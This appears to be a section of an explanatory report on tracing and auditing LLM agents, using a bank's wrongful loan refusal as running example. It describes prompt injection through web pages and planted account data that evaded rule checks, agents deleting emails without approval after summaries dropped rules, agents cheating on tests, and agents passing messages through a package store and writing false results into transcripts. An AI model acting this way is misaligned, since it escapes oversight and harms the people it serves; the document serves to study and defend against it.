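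### Formats for recording the links

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a standard with a general vocabulary for provenance. It describes entities (such as the payslip), activities (such as the income check) and agents, which in PROV can include people and organisations. Its links include use, production and derivation. Wang and colleagues point out that it has no link for support or contradiction, because it describes how something came about and does not compare contents. The bank could use PROV to record that the income figure came from the payslip, but not that the score justified the refusal.

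PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues published in 2025, adapts this vocabulary to AI agents. It adds terms for prompts, model responses, decisions and tool interactions, and for the workflow they belong to. This gives the bank standard names for most of the nodes in the loan graph, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence supported the refusal.

OpenTelemetry divides a run into spans, each a timed record of one operation, and its conventions for generative AI set out what a span should contain. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, these spans record times, the roles of components and identifiers for tool calls, but not how far to trust a source or how many times an agent has used the same approval. The bank could use them to see when each agent acted and which tools it called, but not that an untrusted document had affected a later step.

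Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to outside data and services. Its latest release, announced in July 2026, lets an organisation control centrally which agents may use which systems. Duraphe (2026), in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, calls this a real improvement but says the protocol still has no built-in standards for tracing or logging. If he is right, a bank could follow the protocol and keep no usable record of its agents' calls. Its access settings would show that the lending agent was allowed to query the credit bureau, but not whether it did or whose score it requested. The bank and every outside company whose tools the agent uses would each have to write their own logging rules.

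### From a claim back to its evidence

A complete graph can still be too large to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that arranges the graph around the claims a reviewer wants to check. The software runs alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without changing how the agent works.

LEDGER first copies the session transcript unchanged. Ordinary code then indexes its messages, tool calls and results, and reports any entries it doesn't recognise. Next, a language model groups these records into units of work, such as a command and its output, and groups those into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result. It also adds six types of link: *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked by* and *supports*. A reviewer can start from a claim in the agent's final report, follow the links to the table behind it, and open the command that produced the table.

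Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on two sessions. In one, an agent cleaned a set of air-quality readings and described how pollution varies over a typical day. Its first script failed because it needed software that was not installed. The graph connected the final claim to the tables and the plot, and to the failed script and its fix, which a reader of the finished report would not have known about.

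In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with graphs. Its closing message reported one passing test run, but the graph of its work showed two. The first covered normal use. The agent then checked what should happen if a requested point did not exist, added a safeguard and tested that separately. A reviewer could see from the graph which test covered which behaviour.

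These examples show that the method can produce a useful map, but not that it does so reliably. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the links were correct or whether reviewers found more errors with LEDGER than with a plain transcript. They acknowledge that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. A false *supports* link could do more harm than a missing one, because a reviewer who sees it may stop looking. An organisation could test whether the graph helps reviewers by planting errors in some finished sessions and comparing how many of the errors they catch with and without it.

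### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, engineers want to know where it went wrong, which can be several steps before the wrong answer appears. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, but another misread it at step 16 and left out *Demon Slayer*. As a result, the system answered five instead of six at step 19.

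This example comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for finding such errors. According to *FALAT* (2026), the benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The decisive step is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. A method's step accuracy is the share of runs in which it identifies exactly that step.

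The original study tried three ways of using a language model to find the step. The model could read the whole run at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly halve the part left to search. The best method found the right step in only 14.2% of runs.

Later methods have done much better. DeFA has a language model work out which steps used information from earlier ones. It looks for suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected, then chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA and seven other methods, including the original three, with each of three 2026 models.

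| Method on Who&When | Runs in which it found the exact step |
|---|---|
| Best original method, 2025 | 14.2% |
| The three original methods with 2026 models | 14.7% to 37.5% |
| Strongest competitor to DeFA with each 2026 model | 39.1% to 43.5% |
| DeFA with each 2026 model | 48.9% to 52.7% |

The rise from 14.2% to 37.5% suggests that better models account for much of the progress. DeFA's use of links between steps added another 8 to 10 percentage points over the strongest competitor. With only 184 runs, its best score of 52.7% is uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

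*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also claims the best step accuracy on Who&When, with gains of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over earlier results on the benchmark's two halves. Deng and colleagues combine the halves, so these gains don't show which method is better. Simpler methods still do poorly. In *ReCast* (2026), models from 2026 that checked one step at a time found the right step in about 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and another benchmark, TraceElephant.

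An accuracy of about 50% is useful for deciding where to start reading. DeFA's best version named a step within three steps of the decisive error in 71.7% of runs, so an engineer could often find the error by reading a few steps on either side. But an auditor shouldn't report the named step as the cause without checking it, because the method would be wrong nearly half the time.

The labels in Who&When are also less certain than they look because, as Liao and colleagues note, they rest on expert judgement. To confirm that correcting step 16 would have made the run succeed, someone would have to correct it and let the agents continue, perhaps many times, since they might make a different mistake later.

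Who&When Pro avoids part of this problem by inserting errors at known places. DeFA found the exact step in up to 80.3% of 300 text runs from this benchmark, but the three original methods also scored 64% to 72%. Inserted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones. The benchmark's files can also reveal where the errors are, and *BLADE* (2026) describes removing this information. Anyone comparing scores should check whether the testers did the same.

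TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, is a set of agent traces in which people marked the errors and sorted them by type. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that models that can read very long texts did poorly at finding those errors. It also describes a 2026 study in which Bai and colleagues examined software repairs that passed their tests but left security flaws. The flaws rarely originated in the edit itself. Judges agreed least on where the trouble began when the trace kept only the final file, which is a good reason to keep intermediate versions.

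DeFA has to infer the links between steps from the text, and a wrong inference can lead it to the wrong step. It would have to infer less if, during the run, the harness recorded what each step used. Some failures would still be hard to trace because a graph contains only what happened. If the lending agent never checked the name on the payslip, the graph has no node for that check, and an investigator can notice the omission only by comparing the graph with the procedure the agent should have followed. The links can also be unreliable when an agent shortens its context or rewrites its memory.

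### Rules that need approvals and times

A trace can also show whether an agent broke a rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on recorded runs from three security benchmarks. Most came from AgentDojo, in which agents handle banking, travel and office tasks, and some of the documents they read contain planted instructions. An ordinary program replayed each log and checked five rules, which said that an agent needs approval before a risky action such as deleting data or moving money. The rule on deletion was

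$$\Box\,\forall a\,(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)),$$

where □ again means "always", ∀a means "for every action a", and ◆ means "at some earlier point".

With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 22% to 38%, but even at the lower rate, false alarms would overwhelm most reviewers. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

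The problem was that the logs of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs with GPT-4o contained no approvals, so the program treated every deletion or transfer as unapproved. Flagging every risky type of action without checking the history would have produced the same results. Of the other two benchmarks, one had approvals in 6 of 483 attacks and the other in 2 of 571 records. None of the three recorded real times.

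*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar result from its own test, in which checks based on OpenTelemetry-style records wrongly flagged 35% of 120 harmless runs. It also attributes these errors to missing approval records, though its authors designed both the runs and the record format they were promoting.

These logs come from tests, so they don't show how often businesses record approvals. No approval could occur in AgentDojo, because the user gives only one instruction, at the start. Kekatos and colleagues therefore also examined τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must ask the user before changing anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. Approvals do appear in logs if the agent has to ask for them, but in τ-bench they were only sentences in the conversation, not the separately stored approvals described earlier.

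Linking values to their sources also reduced false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues compared a rule that flagged every transfer with a narrower one that flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not already appeared in the customer's account data. On the banking tasks, the narrower rule reduced alerts on harmless runs from 11 of 25 to 6, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks caught from 79.2% to 70.0%. That trade-off is reasonable for a bank with few reviewers, but not for one that could lose a lot from a single fraudulent transfer.

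The narrower rule creates a new weakness, because an attacker can plant text that looks like account data. In tests, such text hid 94% of the banking runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to trust a recipient only if the name came from a lookup the agent had made. This stopped every evasion tested and caused no extra false alarms. It would not help if an attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

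Other checks are impossible if the log doesn't record times. Suppose a customer's consent to share her data lasts 24 hours. Sharing the data 12 hours after she consents is allowed, and sharing it after 48 hours is a violation, but a log without times would look the same in both cases.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that each log entry include twelve fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the information, how far to trust that source, approval, session, and the state before and after. The harness has this information when it calls a tool, so they expect recording it to take little extra work. These fields would help a bank check whether an agent was allowed to act. They don't include the score, the threshold or the rejected options, so the bank would still need a decision record to explain why the agent refused the loan.

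### Cause and responsibility

Who&When names a "responsible agent" for each failure, but the term means only the program that made the decisive error. When the bank's second agent halved applicants' incomes, engineers needed to know that the income check was at fault so they could repair it. Knowing this would not tell an applicant who owes her an apology or compensation. The trace of her application does not show the people who may have to answer for the error. They might include the engineer who installed the faulty version, the manager who approved it without a test, and the executive who let the fault continue from March to September.

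Choosing the earliest error also makes more sense for repairs than for blame. Suppose the first agent could later have compared the income figure with the payslip and noticed that it was half the correct amount. Getting either step right would have prevented the wrongful refusal, but the income check counts as the error under the benchmark's definition because it came first. A regulator might reasonably care more about the missing comparison, since it was the last chance to prevent the harm. Legal responsibility also depends on statutes and contracts, and moral responsibility on what people knew and could have done. A trace can provide evidence on some of these points, such as whether an employee saw a warning before clicking "confirm".

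In some arrangements, better records may not settle who is responsible. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a mathematical analysis by Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) of people and AI agents working together. Once their combined autonomy passes a certain level and they keep reacting to one another, no rule for assigning responsibility can satisfy four basic requirements at once. In this model, audits and oversight can't solve the problem unless someone also restricts the autonomy. The result applies to a real bank only as far as the bank resembles the model, but it is a reason to decide who will answer for an agent's decisions before the agent starts work, and to limit the agent to decisions that this person can realistically supervise.

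## Where the trail breaks between steps

A complete list of an agent's tool calls may not show why a run failed. The list shows what the agent asked for and what came back. Between calls, the harness may also summarise old messages, load notes from earlier cases or undo a step, and each of these changes what the model sees next. If the lending agent reads the right payslip, fetches the right score and still refuses a loan it should have approved, one of those changes may be the cause, but the tool log doesn't record them.

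*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Deep Shah and Nehal Kathrotia of Google, proposes a record for every state transfer, meaning every point at which the harness moves information between an agent's four stores:

- **Working context:** the text the model receives, along with calculations the server has saved from earlier text.
- **Session history:** the full transcript of one run.
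- **Persistent memory:** notes that last from one run to the next.
- **Environment:** the files, websites and business systems the agent acts on.

*ClawVM* (2026), which describes a different harness design, compares the context to a computer's working memory and the lasting stores to its disk. A harness moves data between the context and the stores much as a computer does, constantly and without the user noticing.

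| Transfer | What the harness does | What can go wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Puts a document or a tool's reply into the context | The model believes a false claim or follows a planted instruction | Source, trust label and fingerprint of each piece of text |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and saved memories | A false or outdated memory gets in | Fingerprints of everything loaded; why each memory qualified |
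| Compaction | Replaces older messages with a summary | The summary omits a rule | Rules and identifiers before and after; a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | Saves something for later runs | A false claim becomes a lasting memory | Source of the claim, its writer and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | Merges or rewrites saved memories | A claim gains authority that its source never had | Entries merged, entries replaced and the result's authority label |
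| Action | Changes something in the environment | The agent acts without permission or uses one approval twice | Tool, details, approval, number of uses and time |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state after an error or a rejected step | Part of the abandoned work survives | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and server state |
| Delegation | Gives a task to another agent | A mistake or an excessive permission passes along | Task and permissions sent; result returned |

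Shah and Kathrotia describe three types of failure. The harness can admit unchecked content, lose something when it rewrites content, or restore an earlier state incompletely.

### Unchecked content

Unchecked content enters through observation, context assembly and memory writes. Shah and Kathrotia cite a 2026 experiment by Zou and colleagues in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved instructions from it to memory and recalled them later on other websites. A log of the later session would show what the agent did on those sites but not the page that caused it. If each memory's record identifies its source text, an investigator can trace the agent's actions back to the page, and the harness can block actions based on memories from untrusted sources.

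A coding agent can run tests before it saves a lesson, although code that passes may still be insecure. Office work such as lending rarely has an equivalent test.

In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84% to 96% of the security rules in coding agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness, so those rules could work only while they were in the context and the model followed them.

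Recording the source of a text doesn't help if the text can supply a false one, as planted text did in the tests by Kekatos and colleagues. Harness code should therefore attach the source label itself when a tool returns its reply, and ignore any claims about origin in the text.

### Summaries that drop rules

To keep a long run within the model's context, the harness periodically has a model summarise the conversation, then continues from the summary. Shah and Kathrotia report that summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints.

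That figure is an average from *Lost in Context Compaction* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that surveyed agent traces. They inserted instructions into long conversations and checked which ones remained after compaction. The results varied widely. Two methods that shortened the text without writing a summary kept almost none of the instructions, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the test. Most of the other summarisers were open-weight models, and many of the conversations were separate chats joined together to make them long enough.

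In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses in real work. Users stated 269 constraints across 44 coding sessions, and 81% of them appeared in the next summary. The summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A bank's rules for its lending agent are mostly of the last two kinds.

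Losses also build up, because the model writes each summary from the one before. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary was missing about one rule on average and the tenth about two. In the two large-context models they could compare, changing how often the harness summarised had little effect on task scores. A dashboard of task results might therefore not show that the summaries had dropped rules.

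A missing rule may not be the cause of a later breach. In the same test, agents began cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain how the cheating started. Two other experiments give better evidence of cause.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction to wait (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction remained (8%).

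The other experiment, from Chen (2026), *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks. No agent broke a rule that was still in its full context. After the context was summarized, agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary omitted it and in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it. Chen asked for very short summaries, which are more likely to omit a rule, and some of these runs included deliberate interference with the summary.

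The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from a DeepSeek model's, though Chen had only 15 runs of each. A bank that records the version of its lending model but not of its summariser could therefore miss the cause of a fault.

The most promising remedy is to store the rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each instruction from the user's messages to a list, which the harness added after the summary. The list held over 90% of the instructions in each of the three kinds of conversation they tested. *ClawVM* likewise calls for the harness to restore instructions by a fixed procedure after every summary. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) also lists summaries that preserve provenance among the field's key challenges.

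An auditor can use such a list to find the summary where a rule was lost. Ordinary software can check whether account numbers were kept, but checking whether a reworded rule still means the same thing requires a model.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the losses, citing a study of coding agents in which replacing old tool outputs with placeholders worked as well as summarising. However, Salle and colleagues note that both methods kept the original task instructions in the context, so neither could lose them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, keeping only the last five turns lost almost every instruction given at the start, even though this method rewrites nothing. Whether the user's instructions stay in the context seems to matter more than whether the text is rewritten.

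### Memories that gain authority

When an agent consolidates its memory, it can keep a claim but lose the limits on its use. Suppose an employer's letter says that lenders don't count overtime, and the bank's credit committee is considering such a rule. The agent should follow the rule only if the committee adopts it, but a memory that reads "Do not count overtime" would be the same whether it came from the committee or the letter.

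In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from widely used systems, with each of seven models, and gave each combination 350 claims that the user had never endorsed. Shah and Kathrotia correctly report that authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, but this means only that it occurred at least once in each of the 48.

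On average, 17.8% of the claims gained authority, 8.2% entered memory with their limits intact and 74% never entered memory. About two-thirds of the stored claims gained authority, which is more worrying. The forty-ninth combination avoided the problem by storing none of the 350 claims.

Zhan and colleagues gave agents a task that depended on memories without any source. The agents took an action in 50.3% of cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of cases where the user had authorised it, so they evidently couldn't distinguish the two cases. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate authority label reduced it to 5.8%, or to 2.7% if the text also mentioned the source.

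In a complete system that predicted the labels automatically, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about as many permitted tasks as before. Only 70 of those cases were new to the system's designers. By the earlier rule for clean samples, finding no forbidden actions in 70 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

A bank would also have to write its own labelling policy. The experiment treated everything from a tool as unendorsed, but a lending agent gets its credit scores from a tool and needs to use them. The policy would need to label the credit bureau's reply differently from an applicant's upload.

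Merging can also preserve facts that are no longer true. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which memory systems that only added entries performed worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. If the bank raised its minimum score from 620 to 640, the consolidation record should show that the new entry replaced the old one.

### Rollbacks that leave something behind

When someone rejects an agent's step, the harness can remove that step from the transcript and continue from an earlier point. Removing the step doesn't restore a deleted file or recall a sent email. The rejected text can also keep affecting the model, even though it no longer appears in anything the harness sends.

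Servers save the model's calculations on earlier text in a key-value cache to avoid repeating them. If the server keeps this cache after the harness deletes a step, the model continues from calculations that include the deleted text. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with an agent that had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. A rejected step had named a different recipient.

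The test had nine versions, each run on seven open-weight models. In 25 of the 63 cases, the agent sent the file to the recipient from the rejected step. That recipient's name was absent from the final request in all 63 cases, so even a perfect log of that request would not have explained the error. Rebuilding the cache from the approved transcript prevented every failure. Telling the model to distrust rejected content only reduced failures from 25 of 45 to 14 of 45 on five of the models.

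The result is good evidence that the fault exists, but it doesn't show how common it is. All 25 failures came from four models, two of which failed every time. The fault also requires a server session that keeps its cache through the rollback. Caches that reuse calculations only for text in the current request are not affected. Zhang and Yang don't know how commercial providers handle their caches.

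To detect the fault, the harness has to record which cache it used after a rollback. A bank that runs its own model can do this, but one that rents a model may have to note that it couldn't see the cache and resend the whole transcript without using any saved state.

If an agent crashes after making a payment and then retries, it may use the same approval to pay twice. The harness can prevent this by keeping a count of each approval's uses in storage that a rollback doesn't reset.

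### A wrongful refusal in eight transfers

Shah and Kathrotia describe a chain of five failures that starts with a web page and ends with an incomplete rollback. A similar chain could run through all eight transfers at the bank.

In February, a warehouse worker applies for a loan. His file includes a letter from his employer saying that lenders don't count overtime, but the bank's policy is to count it. In May, a nurse applies. She earns $38,000 including $7,000 of overtime, a total that is enough for the loan she wants.

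| Transfer | What happens | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads the employer's letter | The letter's label: an applicant's upload, with no authority over policy |
| Compaction | A summary drops the rule "take lending policy only from the policy library" | The list of rules before and after the summary |
| Memory write | The agent saves "lenders don't count this employer's overtime" | The memory's source, which is the letter |
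| Consolidation | The harness shortens this to "do not count overtime" | The merged entry's sources, which include no bank policy |
| Context assembly | In May, the harness loads the memory for the nurse's case | The identifier of the memory it loaded |
| Delegation | The agent asks the second agent for her income without overtime and receives $31,000 | The task as sent and the reply |
| Rollback | An employee rejects the draft refusal and deletes the memory, but the server keeps its cache | The cache identifier, unchanged after the rollback |
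| Action | The agent refuses the loan again and the bank sends the letter | The refusal, linked to the session and cache that produced it |

A tool log for May would show an income check, a reply of $31,000 and a refusal. The second agent answered correctly, so an engineer looking for a faulty tool would not find one. The employee who deleted the memory might also rule out that memory as the cause of the second refusal.

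An investigator with the transfer records could start at the second refusal and find that it used the old cache. They could then trace the $31,000 figure back to the request that excluded overtime, the memory behind that request, and the letter in another person's file. If the bank had deleted February's transcript, the trail would stop at the memory. Shah and Kathrotia therefore say that an organisation must keep the relevant parts of a transcript for as long as it keeps any memory drawn from them.

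These records would show the path the information took, but not how much each step contributed to the refusal. The agent might have saved the employer's claim even if the summary had kept the rule about policy. To find out, the bank would have to rerun February's case with the rule restored to the summary.

### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built software that makes a record at each of the eight transfers, and tested it on 240 runs. Half were harmless and included approved actions, summaries and clean rollbacks. The other half contained planted faults of six kinds, with 20 runs of each:

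- planted instructions with a forged source;
- a rule dropped from a summary;
- a memory that gained authority;
- an approval reused after a rollback;
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place;
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data.

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with standard OpenTelemetry traces of the agent's lifecycle.

| Records used | Faulty runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
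|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lifecycle traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Checking the full records caught 118 of the 120 faulty runs, while checking the tool log caught 20. The checks that used no model missed only runs in which a summary dropped a rule without losing any identifier that software could match. None of the 120 harmless runs were flagged, but the true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, which would produce many false alerts at a bank with thousands of runs a day.

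Shah and Kathrotia then removed parts of the record to see how often they could still identify the faulty step.

| Part removed | Faulty step identified | Runs lost, out of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Links from each piece of text to its sources | 48.3% | 60 |
| Approvals and cache identifiers | 65.0% | 40 |
| Comparisons before and after a rewrite | 83.3% | 18 |

The losses add up to exactly 118, which is what we would expect if each part of the record were the only evidence for certain kinds of planted fault: source links for three kinds, approvals and cache identifiers for two, and the comparisons for dropped rules. The published results don't break the figures down by kind, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the ablations mainly confirm that the software can't find a fault after someone removes the field that records it.

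The main objection to the test is that Shah and Kathrotia planted faults that their records were designed to capture, then compared those records with formats that lack the necessary fields. A tool log can't show that a summary dropped a rule, so its low score was largely settled in advance. The planted faults are relevant because they correspond to failures that other researchers have measured. But the test gave each kind of fault equal weight. At a real bank, one kind might account for nearly all the failures, or most failures might have a cause that the test didn't include.

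Testing the scheme required new runs because the existing collections of failed runs, including Who&When and TRAIL, don't contain the information passed in these transfers.

An independent team could answer the objection by collecting failures from agents doing real work. The team would choose the record format before seeing any failures, and the harness would make all three kinds of record for each run. Investigators who didn't know the cause of a failure would then try to find it, each using only one kind of record. To check their answers, the team would correct the suspected step and rerun the agent several times. The most useful result would be the share of failures that investigators could not explain from the transfer records, because tests with planted faults can't measure it.

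### Gaps that remain

Shah and Kathrotia list several weaknesses in their own proposal. Its records can't cover a channel the harness wasn't built to recognize, and an attacker might flood the harness with so many events that it fails to record some. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a store of software packages. The harness might have recorded each upload as an action, but it would have had no basis for recording the exchange as delegation. Blocking connections that a task doesn't need would reduce this risk, as would a second log kept by the service at the other end.

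Some of the checks depend on models, which can make mistakes or be misled by the text they read. Nobody has measured how well the check for missing rules works on real failures, or what it costs. There is also little evidence on agents that work from screenshots, where software can't simply search a summary for a missing account number.

The design assumes that the harness and the model's server are sound. If either is not, its records could include false results, like those some of OpenAI's agents put into their transcripts in July.

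The design also assumes that the operator can't rewrite the records. In the nurse's case, the operator is the bank. If she disputes the refusal, she would have to rely on evidence held by the organisation she is complaining about, and she could not tell from the transfer records alone whether the bank had changed them.

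## Chain of custody for machine-made records

When police officers collect a knife as evidence, they seal it in a labelled bag, and everyone who later handles the bag signs for it. Those signatures document the chain of custody. A court can use them to establish who collected the knife and who has held it since, and therefore who could have tampered with it.

The same questions apply to the records of the declined loan. The harness made them, the bank holds them, and the bank's administrators could probably change them. A change to a file is harder to spot than a broken seal, because an edited log can look exactly like the original. If the applicant disputes the refusal, the bank has to show that the records it hands over six months later are the ones the harness wrote that afternoon.

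### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla with Autopilot engaged had run through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury found Tesla one-third responsible and liable for about $243 million in damages.

Part of the dispute concerned a snapshot of video and sensor data from around the time of the crash. That month, The Washington Post reported that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have it. The plaintiffs hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then found the snapshot on its own servers. Tesla's side called its handling of the data clumsy but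 denied hiding anything on purpose.

Even if Tesla made an honest mistake, the plaintiffs could not have discovered it from Tesla's answers alone. They succeeded because a computer in the wrecked car still held recoverable data. An applicant refused by a bank's agent has no such computer to examine, since every copy of the record is probably on computers belonging to the bank or its suppliers.

### Hash chains

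A hash function is a calculation that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each record carries a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i),$$

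where $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log of the declined loan has four records:

1. The credit bureau returns a score of 612.
2. The second agent reads a payslip in another applicant's name.
3. The first agent compares 612 with the minimum of 620.
4. The first agent refuses the loan.

To hide the mix-up, an employee edits record 2 to name the right applicant. An auditor then recalculates all the fingerprints.

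| What the employee changes | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Record 2 | $h_2$ doesn't match record 2 |
| Record 2 and $h_2$ | $h_3$ doesn't match, because the harness calculated it from the old $h_2$ |
| Record 2, $h_2$ and $h_3$ | $h_4$ doesn't match |
| Record 2, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ | Everything matches |

The complete forgery works unless someone beyond the employee's reach has kept the original $h_4$. With a hash chain, someone therefore still has to protect one short code, rather than thousands of records.

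The bank may also have to erase personal data, which could break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission and logging system for agents that avoids this by calculating each fingerprint from a digest of the sensitive content. The bank can then erase the content, and an auditor can still check the chain and see what the system decided.

### Signatures, changing keys and separate storage

A plain hash chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can alter records and recalculate the chain. With digital signatures, the recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the private key can't sign altered records. But if the bank's management controls the key, management can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

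An intruder could also steal the key. A log has forward integrity if such a theft doesn't let the intruder forge earlier records. One way to achieve this is to use each key only once. The recorder uses key $k_i$ to calculate a check code for record $i$, derives the next key as $k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$, and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over at record 500 gets $k_{500}$ and can forge every record from then on, but can't work backwards to $k_{499}$. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described such logs in 1999. Checking the records requires the starting key, which an outsider must hold because a bank that had it could derive every later key and forge the whole log.

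Separate storage, as described earlier, keeps the agent from altering the log. Some storage services also prevent anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a record for a set period. *aiAuthZ* moves both the log and the permission checks off the agent's machine, which holds no keys.

### Merkle trees

An auditor needs every record after record 2 to check it against the chain's final fingerprint. In a bank's log, many of those records would concern other applicants. A Merkle tree lets the bank prove that one record belongs to a set without showing the others.

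The software calculates a fingerprint $f_i$ for each record, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until a single one, the root, is left. For four records:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(f_1, f_2),\; H(f_3, f_4)\big).$$

To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the bank supplies the record, $f_1$ and $H(f_3, f_4)$. The auditor calculates $f_2$ from the record, combines it with $f_1$, combines the result with $H(f_3, f_4)$, and compares the final hash with the root. A tree of four records therefore needs two supplied hashes. Each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so 20 hashes are enough for $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576 records. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

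This kind of proof can't show that the tree contains every record about the applicant. The bank could prove that the refusal is in the log without mentioning an earlier draft approval.

### Anchoring the log outside the organisation

Anchoring means depositing a fingerprint or root somewhere the organisation can't change it. If someone later rewrote the log, its root would no longer match the deposited one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several ways to do this: sending signed summaries to other parties, using a timestamping authority that certifies when it received a fingerprint, publishing to a transparency log (a public list built so that outsiders can detect changes), or writing the root to a public blockchain.

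Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without having agreed in advance on whom to trust. This is useful if one company's agent gives work to another's and something goes wrong. It matters less to a bank, because a regulator could name an acceptable timestamping service. They acknowledge that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. Even with a blockchain, outsiders need to know which entries belong to the company, so the company has to publish that information somewhere they trust.

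An anchor also doesn't give anyone access to the record. If Tesla's cars had deposited a fingerprint of each crash snapshot with an independent service, the plaintiffs could have shown that a snapshot existed. They would still have needed Tesla, or a chip from the car, to see what it contained.

### The Agent Flight Recorder and its tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines these mechanisms. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules the harness checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also records the information and code involved and which agent requested the work. It leaves out the model's chain of thought, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

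The software converts each record to a standard sequence of bytes, because otherwise two programs could write the same number differently and get different hashes. It then adds the record to a hash chain. After every 100 records, it builds a Merkle tree, combines the tree's root with the previous batch's result, and writes the new result to a blockchain. The full contents can stay in encrypted storage with a separate key for each event, so the bank could give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. If a court forced the bank to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient could read all 100 events.

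Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events, at ten positions for each type of attack. In a fork, someone keeps two versions of the log and shows different ones to different people.

| Attack | Detected with the hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
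| Changing the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

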